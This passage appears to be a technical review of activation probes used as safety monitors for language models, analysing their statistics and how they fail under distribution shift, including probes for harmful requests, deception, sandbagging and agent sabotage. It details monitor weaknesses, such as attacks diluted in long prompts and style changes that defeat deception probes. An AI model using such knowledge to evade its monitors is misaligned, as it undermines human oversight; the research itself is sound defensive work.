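**The wrong covariance.** Replacing Σ_tot with the within-class covariance Σ makes the MCS exactly s/z. The MCS then no longer levels off as s grows, so it no longer offsets the curve of the AUROC. On the truthfulness data, this replacement lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.83.

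The derivation uses the Fisher direction, w_T = Σ⁻¹δ, as its reference, and logistic regression approximates this direction well on these data. R² fell to 0.79 when the reference was the difference of means, which is far from the Fisher direction.

When classes overlap heavily, z is small and the slope depends on z (see the last column of the table). Each task therefore has its own line. In simulations with z between 0.1 and 2, a single line for all tasks had an R² of 0.67.

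**Unequal class sizes.** If a fraction π of the examples is positive, the factor ¼ in the formula becomes π(1 − π), which makes the slope steeper. In simulations where positives made up between 0.4% and 50% of the data, R² was 0.84. Class imbalance matters for monitors because harmful requests are rare in live traffic.

### Why it explains transfer more than it forecasts it

Rearranging the closed form shows what the MCS measures:

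MCS = [ s/√(4 + s²) ] / [ z/√(4 + z²) ]

When the classes are equally common, s/√(4 + s²) is the correlation between the source probe's score and the target label. The MCS divides this by the same correlation for the best possible linear score, which is above 0.995 once z exceeds 20. For large z, the MCS is therefore almost exactly the correlation between the probe's scores and the correct labels. The AUROC measures the same relation using ranks, so it makes sense that the MCS and AUROC rise together.

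In the experiments, z was above 20 for every dataset and in the hundreds for most. These values are probably inflated, because they come from the half of the target data used for fitting. Each half had about 2,000 examples or fewer, which is less than the number of features, so some direction separates the classes almost perfectly whatever the true SNR. By comparison, an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out data requires an SNR of only 2.3. When a reference probe fits its half this closely, its scores there nearly reproduce the labels, so the MCS is again close to a direct measurement of the source probe's performance.

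Computing the MCS also requires labelled target data, to find w_T. Anyone who has these data can calculate the source probe's AUROC on them directly. The MCS is more useful for understanding why probes transfer differently, since it shows that two probes with very different weights can be nearly equivalent on a given target.

Ying and colleagues suggest using an unsupervised method to find the reference direction, which would remove the need for target labels, but they have not tested this. It would work only if the method found the direction that matches the target labels, rather than another direction that separates the unlabelled examples equally well.

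## Whether Gaussian models describe network activations

Most of the exact results so far are for Gaussian data. Applying them to probes rests on five premises:

- Within each class, the probe's scores are close to Gaussian.
- The activations vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in all the others.
- The training examples are independent.
- The number of features and the number of training examples are of similar size.
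- A shift changes the means and covariances of the activations, while the network stays the same.

Some formulas need only part of this list. For example, converting an SNR into an AUROC requires only Gaussian scores, whereas the detection threshold for a spike depends on the eigenvalues, γ and independence.

### Gaussian scores

A probe's score is a weighted sum of many features, so its distribution tends towards a Gaussian. The features don't have to be independent, because under mild conditions most directions in a high-dimensional space give nearly Gaussian projections. However, training selects a probe's direction to separate the classes, so what holds for most directions may not hold for the probe's.

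Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, work out how training affects this argument. In their model, each example is a weighted sum of p independent factors. A small, fixed number q of informative factors have different means in the two classes, and the rest are noise. In the proportional limit, the score of a new example has the same distribution as

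r = ym + σg + ψ₁e₁ + … + ψ_q e_q

Here y is the label (±1), g is a standard Gaussian variable, and e_k is the random part of informative factor k. Together, the noise factors contribute the Gaussian term σg, whatever their individual distributions. The informative factors keep their own distributions because the classifier gives each a substantial weight. The error rates therefore match those of Gaussian data with the same means and covariances only if the informative factors are Gaussian within each class.

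One of their examples has two clusters in each class. The class means are ±√2 on a single informative factor, and the random part adds +1 or −1 with equal probability. The positive clusters therefore lie at 0.41 and 2.41 and the negative ones at −0.41 and −2.41. A classifier that uses the true direction makes no errors, but the Gaussian formula predicts an error of 7.9%.

The Gaussian formula is more accurate when the direction has to be learned from few examples. If all features have variance 1, the difference of means has an error of 1.6% at γ = 0.1, where the formula gives 8.4%. At γ = 4, the error is 21.4% and the formula gives 20.7%, because errors in the weights add so much Gaussian noise to the scores that the clusters have little effect on the error.

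Clusters also affect the choice of training method. Mai and Liao prove that least squares learns an equivalent classifier on clustered data and on matching Gaussian data, so it can't exploit the clusters. Logistic regression can, and in their simulations it was more accurate than least squares even when each method used its best ridge penalty.

In *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021), Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues tested the Gaussian model on real images. They derived the exact error of many linear classifiers on Gaussian classes with any means and covariances. They then measured the mean and covariance of each class in two sets of 784-pixel images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing and accessories, and put these into their formulas. The predicted errors of ridge logistic regression agreed well with the measured ones over a range of training set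 sizes, and still did when they replaced the pixels with random non-linear features. One class contained all the even digits, so it presumably had at least five clusters, yet a single Gaussian described it well enough. However, these experiments did not use the activations of a trained network, and the test images came from the same distribution as the training images.

The best evidence about activations comes from Ying and colleagues, who measured the skewness and kurtosis of their Llama and Qwen probes' scores. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution, and kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are compared with a Gaussian's. Skewness was within ±0.5 in 73% of cases and kurtosis within ±1 in 79%. Most of the heavy tails came from the dataset on sycophantic lying.

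Deviations of this size should have little effect on AUROC, but they matter for a monitor with a low false-positive rate. Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom has an excess kurtosis of exactly 1, so it would just pass the check. If scores follow this distribution, a threshold set for 0.1% false positives under a Gaussian assumption gives about 0.3%, and one set for 0.01% gives about 0.1%. Thresholds for rare alarms should therefore come from a large sample of real scores, not from a fitted Gaussian.

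Heavy tails can also arise when all the features of an example share a random scale, so that some examples have much longer activation vectors than others. Summing features doesn't average this out, because the scale multiplies the whole sum. Mai and Liao review results showing that the sample eigenvalues and the classification error then depend on the distribution of the scale. Rescaling every activation vector to the same length would remove most of the effect.

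### A few strong directions over a bulk

The leading directions of real activations carry a lot of information about the label. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes to distinguish answers given under an honest system prompt from answers given under an instruction to answer falsely. The probes used only the leading principal components of activations from four Gemma 3 models, which have 1,152 to 5,376 features. One component gave an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.80 depending on the model, five gave at least 0.91, and ten gave at least 0.97. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.95 on three deception datasets for probes trained on the target and restricted to 100 components.

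The strongest direction may have little to do with the label. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, measured the angle between the leading component of harmless prompts and the difference between the harmful and harmless means. The angle averaged 82° across 12 small models, so only about 2% of the squared length of the class difference lay along the leading component.

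The first principal component's share of the variance differs greatly between datasets and models. When Kumar applied principal component analysis to differences between honest and deceptive activations, this share ranged from 16% in the 4-billion-parameter model to 90% in the 27-billion-parameter model, both on the same dataset. These shares are only indirect evidence for the theory, which concerns the covariance within each class.

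Kumar also tested whether any component was stronger than expected by chance, by flipping the signs of randomly chosen difference vectors and recomputing the eigenvalues, 1,000 times. None was, and Kumar concluded that the signal consists of many directions that are each too weak to detect. But flipping the sign of a vector d leaves the matrix ddᵀ unchanged, so the flipped data have the same total squared length along every direction as the real data, and the test could hardly have detected even a very strong component.

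A low effective dimension, such as the value below 100 for the truthfulness data, doesn't show that there are separate spikes either. One common measure of effective dimension is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. With 8,192 features and eigenvalues that decline as a power law, λⱼ = 1/j, the effective dimension is only 56, but no gap separates spikes from a bulk. Njaradi and colleagues found an approximate power law in Pythia's activations.

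With such a spectrum, there is no single detection threshold. A sample eigenvector mixes mainly with directions of similar variance, and a standard approximation for the part of its squared length that lies off the true direction is

1 − cos² ≈ (1/n) × sum over k ≠ j of λⱼλₖ/(λⱼ − λₖ)²

For λⱼ = 1/j and n = 2,000, the squared cosine is 0.99 for the first component, 0.94 for the fifth and 0.81 for the tenth. By the twentieth, neighbouring directions are so mixed that the approximation fails. The number of accurately estimated components grows roughly as √n, so more data improve the estimates gradually, whereas in the spiked model a direction becomes detectable at a particular n. Mixing has less effect on probes that keep the leading m components, because it harms them only when it occurs between kept and discarded components.

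### Independent examples

Datasets for probes often contain related examples. Their effect depends on whether the related examples have the same label.

Kumar's main dataset has 1,000 questions, each answered once honestly and once deceptively, so the two activations for a question share its content. Suppose this content accounts for a fraction ρ of each feature's variance. Subtracting one class mean from the other cancels the content's contribution, so the error in the estimated difference has only 1 − ρ times the variance it would have with independent examples.

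The covariance becomes harder to estimate because there are fewer different questions. The squares of two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ have a correlation of ρ², so n paired examples estimate a variance only as well as n/(1 + ρ²) independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, a training set of 1,200 examples in complete pairs is equivalent to about 660 independent examples. For the largest Gemma model, this raises γ from 4.5 to 8.1.

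When related examples share a label, the class means suffer too. This happens when someone treats every token of a text as a separate training example. If a text has m tokens and the correlation between them is ρ, then N tokens are worth

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent examples for estimating a class mean. For instance, 100 texts of 200 tokens each give 20,000 tokens, but with ρ = 0.1 they are worth only about 960. With 5,376 features, γ appears to be 0.27 but is effectively 5.6. Longer texts would hardly help, because 100 texts can never be worth more than 1,000 examples at this correlation. Kumar avoids the problem by using only the last token of each response, and Ying and colleagues by averaging over the response.

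Related examples can also distort a test if they are split between the training and test sets. For the difference of means with features of variance 1, a training example that shares a fraction ρ of its variance with a test example moves the test score by about ργ towards the training example's label. Held-out accuracy therefore looks too high when tokens from the same text are split between the sets, and too low when related pairs with opposite labels are. Keeping all examples from the same text or question in one set prevents both errors.

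### Comparable numbers of features and examples

The table gives γ for several published experiments, counting every training example as independent.

| Study | Model and data | Features | Training examples | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emneby and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, birth years | 4,096 | 8,000 | 0.51 |
| Kumar | Gemma 3 1B, deception | 1,152 | 1,200 | 0.96 |
| Kumar | Gemma 3 4B, deception | 2,560 | 1,200 | 2.1 |
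| Kumar | Gemma 3 12B, deception | 3,840 | 1,200 | 3.2 |
| Kumar | Gemma 3 27B, deception | 5,376 | 1,200 | 4.5 |
| Llorente-Saguer | Qwen2.5 0.5B, harmful requests | 896 | 200 | 4.5 |
| Llorente-Saguer | Qwen3.5 0.8B, harmful requests | 1,024 | 200 | 5.1 |
| Ying and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B, sycophantic lying | 8,192 | about 2,000 | 4.1 |
| Ying and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B, sandbagging | 8,192 | about 500 | 16 |
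| Ying and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B, role-play | 8,192 | about 185 | 44 |

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains deception probes for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on small datasets of about 200 facts each.

γ is above one half in every row, so a linear classifier could almost certainly fit random labels, and the proportional limit is the appropriate theory. Mai and Liao's formulas for this limit matched simulations with 200 features and 600 examples, so p and n don't need to be very large.

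But two probes with the same γ can behave very differently, because γ counts all features equally and a ridge penalty practically removes many of them. A ridge fit effectively estimates tr(Σ(Σ + κI)⁻¹) weights, where κ is the effective penalty. For 5,376 features with eigenvalues 1/j and κ = 0.01, this is about 400 weights. With 1,200 examples, that is 0.33 effective weights per example, compared with a γ of 4.5.

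Llorente-Saguer's results also suggest that γ overstates the difficulty. The difference of means reached an average AUROC of 0.975 and stopped improving at about 50 training examples per class. If all directions had equal variance and the AUROC were 0.975 at γ = 5, halving the training set would double γ and reduce the AUROC to about 0.94. The early plateau suggests that most features add little noise to the estimated direction.

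### A fixed network

The formulas for distribution shift apply one set of classifier weights to the same features on source and target. This holds when an unchanged network receives new prompts, but not when the network is fine-tuned, because the same prompt then produces different activations. One can still measure the new means and covariances, but comparing the old and new prompts is not enough to predict them, because they also depend on how fine-tuning changed the network.

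Llorente-Saguer compared harm directions in base models and in versions tuned to follow instructions. In three model families, tuning rotated the direction by 17° to 39°, and using the base model's direction on the tuned model lowered AUROC by at most 0.010. In Gemma 3, the rotation was 73°, and the base model's direction had an AUROC of 0.922 on the tuned model, compared with 0.979 for the tuned model's own direction. If all directions had equal variance, this rotation would multiply the SNR by cos 73° = 0.29 and reduce the AUROC to 0.72. The loss therefore depends on the covariance as well as the angle.

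The features can change without any fine-tuning. In the same layer of the same models, the harm direction from each feature's maximum over the tokens was about 73° from the direction given by its value at the last token. Each direction still had an AUROC above 0.90 on the other kind of feature. A probe may therefore still work after a change in how the activations are extracted, but theory that assumes a fixed feature space can't guarantee it.

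Means and covariances can also summarise a shift poorly when it affects only a few examples. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are standard Gaussian and the threshold gives 0.1% false positives. In the target data, 1% of these prompts are in a new language and score 4 higher. The false-positive rate rises to 0.9%, but a Gaussian with the new mean and variance predicts only 0.23%. A monitor's false positives are therefore worth measuring separately for each recognisable group of prompts.

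### Diagnosing probes from their spectra

If these premises held closely enough, one could use the eigenvalues of the activations to judge whether a probe is reliable. Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, proposes such a test. Let Γ be the average of hhᵀ over activation vectors h, and let Δ be the largest error, in any direction, of its estimate from n examples. Huang compares Δ with the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th eigenvalues of Γ. The sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated leading subspaces is at most

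Δ / gap

If few examples lie near the decision boundary, a small angle also means the probe and the best linear classifier in the true subspace rarely give different labels.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Huang acknowledges, and it is very strict when there are many features. For a single spike over an identity covariance at γ = 4, Δ is at least γ + 2√γ = 8, so a spike passes the test only if its strength exceeds 8. The detection threshold is only 2, and at a strength of 8 the squared cosine is already 0.63. Huang's estimate of the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of p, but Huang treats the length of the activation vectors as bounded, and that length grows as √p if every feature has variance 1.

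Γ doesn't involve the labels, so a probe restricted to a stable leading subspace can still be consistently poor. Huang tested the method only on synthetic Gaussian and Student-t data, with 100 to 1,000 examples, and not on network activations or under distribution shift. On the Student-t data, clipping extreme values made the subspace more stable, but clipping too much reduced the gap.

Other researchers have applied spectral methods to real networks for a different purpose, detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model generates) and unfamiliar inputs. *EigenTrack* (2025), which Ettori (2026) describes further in *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning*, computes statistics of the activations' eigenvalues as the model generates text, including their entropy, the gaps between them and their distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law. A small recurrent network then classifies the sequence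 of statistics. Ettori reports state-of-the-art results on language and vision-language models. Good detection doesn't show that the Marchenko–Pastur law describes the activations, because the recurrent network can use the distance from the law as a feature whether or not the law holds. EigenTrack is also a trained classifier, so it can itself fail under distribution shift.

*Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the Marchenko–Pastur bulk as a reference for activations that resemble noise, which assumes independent entries with equal variance. With 2,000 independent examples of 8,192 features whose true covariance eigenvalues are 1/j, roughly a hundred sample eigenvalues would exceed the bulk's upper edge, although the true spectrum has no separate spikes. Only the first ten or so directions could be estimated well. An eigenvalue above the edge is therefore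 good evidence that the variances are unequal, but it doesn't show that its eigenvector is accurate.

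## How monitors built on activations fail under shift

A probe can fail on new data because the class difference along its direction has changed, because its scores vary more within each class, or because the scores have moved relative to the threshold. Each cause needs a different repair, but studies often report only accuracy on the new dataset, which all three can lower.

### What retraining on the target can establish

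The most useful extra test is to train a new probe on some labelled target examples and evaluate it on others. If the new probe works where the old one failed, the activations still contain the information, but the old probe's direction was wrong for the target distribution. The table applies this test to the two-feature classifier from the first section, which has weights (1, 1) and a threshold of zero.

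| Change on the target | AUROC, old weights | AUROC, retrained | Error rate at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class means move closer together | 0.76 | 0.76 | 31% |
| Class means swap | 0.08 | 0.92 | 84% |
| Variance of feature 2 rises | 0.67 | 0.92 | 38% |
| All scores rise by 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 26% |

Retraining repairs both a reversed class difference and added variance, so its success doesn't show which one caused the failure. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, an AUROC well below 0.5 shows that the class difference has changed sign, because added variance alone pushes the AUROC towards 0.5 but never past it. In other cases, telling the two apart requires the means and variances of the old probe's scores within each target class. These are easy to calculate from labelled target data, but researchers rarely report them.

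A retrained probe can also fail because it has too few target examples. With 8,192 features of equal variance, 200 examples and ‖μ‖ = 2, a difference-of-means probe is 72% accurate, while the best possible classifier reaches 97.7%. And a retrained probe can succeed by using a surface feature that predicts the label only in the target dataset.

### Harmful-request probes that respond to wording

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to recognise harmful prompts from the last-layer activations of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from one of two public datasets. Every probe was at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources. The probes detected between 0% and 43% of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful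 prompts not used in training.

These detection rates were measured at a fixed threshold, and the study gives no AUROC, but moving the threshold would not have fixed the probes. They also flagged 5% to 21% of the prompts in Dolly, an unseen collection of harmless instructions. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench prompts than of Dolly prompts. If the scores on each collection are Gaussian with equal variance, the reported rates imply an AUROC of about 0.73 for the best of the 28 comparisons with Dolly and below 0.5 for half of them (calculated here).

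To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts. When GPT-4o paraphrased them to change their form as well, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

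The phrasing and the trigger words are therefore spurious features. Paraphrasing changes several properties of a prompt at once, so the experiment doesn't show exactly which features the probes used, only that the class difference along the probes' direction came largely from something other than harm.

Wang and colleagues also trained probes directly on HarmBench and AdvBench, and these were at least 98.6% accurate on held-out prompts. By the retraining test, the activations contained the information needed to classify these prompts. But a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on the same kind of split, and usually above 95%, so the retrained probes may have learned only the wording of their own datasets. Their accuracy shows that the old direction was wrong for the new prompts, but it is weak evidence that the new direction detects harm.

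### Deception probes across datasets and styles

Kumar trained the Gemma 3 deception probes each on one of three datasets. The first, RepE, contains the honest and deceptive answers described in the previous section, which differ only in the system prompt. The second, Role, contains role-play scenarios that call for deception. In the third, MASK, the deceptive answers contradict the model's estimated belief. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on its own dataset, and the table gives its AUROC on the other two.

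| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepE → Role | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| RepE → MASK | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Role → RepE | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Role → MASK | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| MASK → RepE | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| MASK → Role | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so threshold movement can't explain these results. Added variance also can't explain the values between 0.15 and 0.22, where the class difference along the probe's direction must have reversed. For the many values near 0.5, the experiment doesn't show whether the class difference vanished or extra variance obscured it. All the targets pass the retraining test, since a probe trained on each dataset works well on that dataset.

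The RepE probe apparently detects the instruction to lie, or the state that this instruction produces, whether or not the model lies, which helps explain the failures. In 29% to 41% of the RepE examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. In the two models where Kumar checked this, the probe separated these correct answers from honest ones as well as it separated real lies from honest answers, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in both cases. There is little reason to expect such a probe to work on MASK, where the deceptive label depends on the model's belief.

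Kumar also checked whether the probes failed because they used the wrong layer. For the two largest models, refitting the source probe at the best layer for the target lowered the mean AUROC by 0.05 and 0.03, so the choice of layer doesn't seem to be the cause. The averages in this check differ from those in the transfer table (0.71 against 0.57 for the 12B model), so the exact changes are uncertain.

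In a separate test, Kumar applied the RepE probes to answers in eight styles, including pirate, poet, robot and formal academic. Each style had 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers. The mean AUROC was 0.65 for the 1B model, 0.76 for 4B, 0.61 for 12B and 0.49 for 27B. Each test used a single style, so a uniform offset would not have changed the AUROC. The class difference or the variance must have changed, but Kumar doesn't measure them separately. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the cues that the probe relied on.

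Kumar then added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probes on the other four. The table gives the mean AUROC on the held-out styles.

| Probe | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no added styles | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Second experiment, no added styles | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Second experiment, four added styles | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Most of the 27B model's recovery appeared before any styles were added, although Kumar attributes the recovery to the varied training data. The second experiment used layer 34 of that model instead of layer 27, which may account for the jump from 0.49 to 0.92. Kumar mentions no change of layer for the 4B model, so the difference between its two results without added styles is unexplained. Adding the styles gave a smaller gain of about 0.06 in both models. In the second experiment, the 27B probe was no more fragile than the 4B probe,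 even without the added styles, so the apparent effect of model size may depend on the layer.

### Attacks in long prompts

The linear Gemini probe of Kramár and colleagues, which averages over tokens, caught most short attacks but hardly any long ones. Its false-positive rate was 1.05% on ordinary short prompts and 0.5% on harmless long ones. If the scores are Gaussian with equal variance in both classes, the detection and false-positive rates imply an SNR of 3.4 on short prompts and 0.2 on long ones. The second figure is very rough because the probe apparently flagged only two of 231 long attacks, judging by the reported percentages. Still, lowering the threshold would have gained little.

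Dilution explains this well, because the short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, and Kramár and colleagues built the long prompts by adding code repositories until the prompts neared Gemini's limit of about a million. The added code could also increase the variance of the scores, since repositories differ, but averaging over more tokens could reduce it. The paper reports neither the means nor the variances, so an increase in variance is plausible but not shown.

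Other designs combine the tokens differently. An attention probe takes an average whose weights depend on the activations, so it can in principle give the harmful part most of the weight. A MultiMax probe has several learned directions, called heads, and takes the highest-scoring token for each. The rolling attention probe computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages.

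| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The two attention rows compare the same design trained without and with long prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data reduced the share of long attacks it missed from 87.9% to 1.3%, so the activations contained the information needed to detect these attacks. Rolling attention did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts, which takes far fewer resources than training on long ones.

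Taking a maximum prevents dilution but causes more false positives on long prompts. A longer harmless prompt has more tokens, and so more chances that one of them scores above a fixed threshold. Suppose a threshold flags 0.3% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens each. If the token scores were independent, the same threshold would flag 93% of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens. Real token scores are far from independent, but the false-positive rate of MultiMax still rose from 0.3% on ordinary short prompts to 7.8% on long ones, and with 20 heads it rose from 1.1% to 82.1%. Averaging within windows before taking the maximum probably helps because one extreme token then counts for less.

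The researchers also tested a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes prompts with intermediate scores to a language model. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide. Such a cascade can only correct the probe's mistakes on prompts that score near its threshold. If dilution moves a long attack's score well into the harmless range, the probe won't pass the attack to the language model.

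### Thresholds on successor models and new prompts

Developers often replace a model with a successor trained from the same base, so it matters whether a probe for the old model works on the new one. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four Qwen and Llama base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model. The reasoning models were made by distillation, which here means further training on texts written by a stronger model.

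The training data came from XSTest, whose 450 prompts pair dangerous requests with harmless ones that use the same alarming words. On held-out XSTest prompts, moving the probes to a successor model changed their AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the difference between the class means had rotated by 17° to 35°. Probes trained on the successors had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.96, compared with 0.87 to 0.94 for the transferred probes, so retraining improved AUROC only slightly.

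The probes' threshold transferred less well than their ranking of prompts. Tsatsos also applied the probes to OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. At the default threshold, an estimated probability of harm of one half, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts on the base models, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models. The AUROC between toxic and harmless prompts changed by only −0.015 to +0.042. The probes therefore ranked the prompts about as well after the change of model, and the main problem was where the scores lay relative to the threshold.

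Moving from XSTest to OR-Bench on the same model hurt the ranking more, lowering the AUROC from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84. For the Llama model, it fell from 0.91 to 0.67, equivalent to a drop in SNR from 1.9 to 0.6. A text-only classifier also fell, from 0.73 to 0.64, so part of the loss may come from harder prompts. Tsatsos didn't retrain on OR-Bench, so it's unclear whether the activations lack the information or the probes have the wrong direction. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so their false alarms are concentrated on prompts that sound dangerous.

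Tsatsos also set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, and found that it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. Overfitting may explain some of this drop. The default threshold of zero caught 59% to 81% of the same toxic prompts, so the XSTest threshold must have been well above zero. Held-out XSTest scores are unlikely to give such a high threshold. At an AUROC of about 0.9, a threshold midway between the classes catches only about 80% to 85% of unsafe prompts, so catching 90% would take a lower one. Scores on the training prompts would give a high threshold, because these probes have 8 to 11 features per training example and each training example pushes its own score in the correct direction. If the threshold came from training scores, it would have been too high even for new XSTest prompts. Setting thresholds on held-out examples avoids this part of the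 problem.

### Probes that predict a model's errors

Some monitors estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 such probes, mostly on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and tested them under progressively larger shifts. They scored each probe by discarding the answers it rated least reliable and checking how correct the rest were. A score of 1 means the probe ranked the answers as well as possible, 0 is chance, and a negative score is worse than chance.

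The table gives results for Llama, averaged over three question-answering datasets with short answers. The probes are small neural networks applied to one layer's activations. The last column uses the probability that the model assigned to its own answer instead of a probe.

| Training data | Middle-layer probe | Last-layer probe | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
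| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so a uniform offset can't have caused the decline. In the retraining test, linear probes still performed well when trained and tested on each distribution separately. The researchers conclude that the relation between activations and correctness changes from one distribution to another. The negative scores support this, since they mean the probe's ordering partly reversed. For the positive scores, a weaker relation and added variance both remain possible, and the study doesn't distinguish between them.

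Averaging activations over the whole response or using only the last token made little difference on the source task, where the scores were 0.58 and 0.57. On a different task, averaging scored 0.25 and the last token scored 0.09. The method of fitting a linear probe also mattered. With 1,800 training examples and about 4,000 features, an exact least-squares fit fell from 0.39 on the source to 0.05 on the target, while gradient descent fell from 0.52 to 0.26. The exact fit may have fallen further because it puts noisy weights on low-variance directions, but those weights were not measured.

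For longer answers, such as summaries, the middle-layer probe's performance fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12. Part of this loss depends on the definition of a correct answer. When a language model judged correctness in both training and testing on one of these datasets, the probe's performance fell from 0.69 to 0.46 on a different task. With an automatic consistency score, it fell from 0.39 to 0.19.

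The answer probability is not learned from a probe's training data, so it does not suffer when examples differ from that data. Stacey and colleagues therefore tried combining it with the probe, relying more on the probability the further an example is from the probe's training data. On short answers, the combined method scored 0.57 to 0.61 in all four shifted settings for Llama. It doesn't help with long answers, where the answer probability is no better than chance.

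Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to grade the proficiency of language learners' essays from nine collections in seven languages. Average agreement with the human grades, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.587 when the training data included essays from every collection and 0.379 when the probes were tested on a collection left out of training. The probes' lead over a classifier that used only text, sentence and word lengths shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Several things change at once between collections, which can make it hard to find the cause of the failure.

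The collections differ in language, topic, grading method and the proportion of each grade. The agreement score compares predicted grades with true ones, so an offset in the predictions would lower it even if the ranking were perfect. Including the target collection in training isn't a clean test of retraining either, because a probe can identify the collection and predict its most common grades, which would improve agreement without measuring proficiency.

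### Probes that carried over to new data

Some probes still work on new data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o generated the training texts. They tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental-health discussions and conversations in which the model uses tools. The mean AUROC on the new data was above 0.91, according to the study's workshop abstract.

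The training data may explain much of this success. GPT-4o varied the tone, length, language and style of the examples, and the researchers removed texts that a simple word-count classifier could label too easily. These steps eliminated some of the cues that misled the probes of Wang and colleagues. It also helps that evidence of high stakes is often spread over a whole conversation, so averaging over tokens does less harm.

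The test was easier than real use because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test examples, which keeps the meaning of the label nearly constant, and because the researchers discarded examples with intermediate ratings. Even on this easier test, adding just 32 labelled examples from the target datasets raised the AUROC, and with more examples the probes outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Since AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, the extra examples must have improved the probes' directions.

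*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a success on a harder shift. Probes trained on a dataset of false statements detected sabotage by AI agents in two simulated environments, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. The training texts were off-policy (not produced by the monitored model), whereas the sabotage was the model's own behaviour. Transfer improved with larger probes and more training data, and the probes outperformed every text monitor that saw only the agents' actions. This is evidence that deception probes can generalise, even though Kumar's probes, trained on narrower data, mostly didn't. The paper also warns that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

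### False alarms when harmful cases are rare

Most of these studies test on datasets with many positive examples, but harmful requests are rare in live traffic. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor detects 90% of harmful requests with a false-positive rate of 1%. Among a million requests, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is 9,999. The share of flagged requests that are truly harmful, called the precision, is

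90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

This monitor is already better than most of those above. If scores are Gaussian with equal variance, detecting 90% of positives at a 1% false-positive rate requires an SNR of 3.6, or an AUROC of 0.995. At that false-positive rate, the best high-stakes probe detected only 43% of positives, and the best language-model monitor in the same comparison detected 55%. For half of its flags to be correct while it still catches 90% of harmful requests, the monitor would need a false-positive rate of 0.009%, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.9998.

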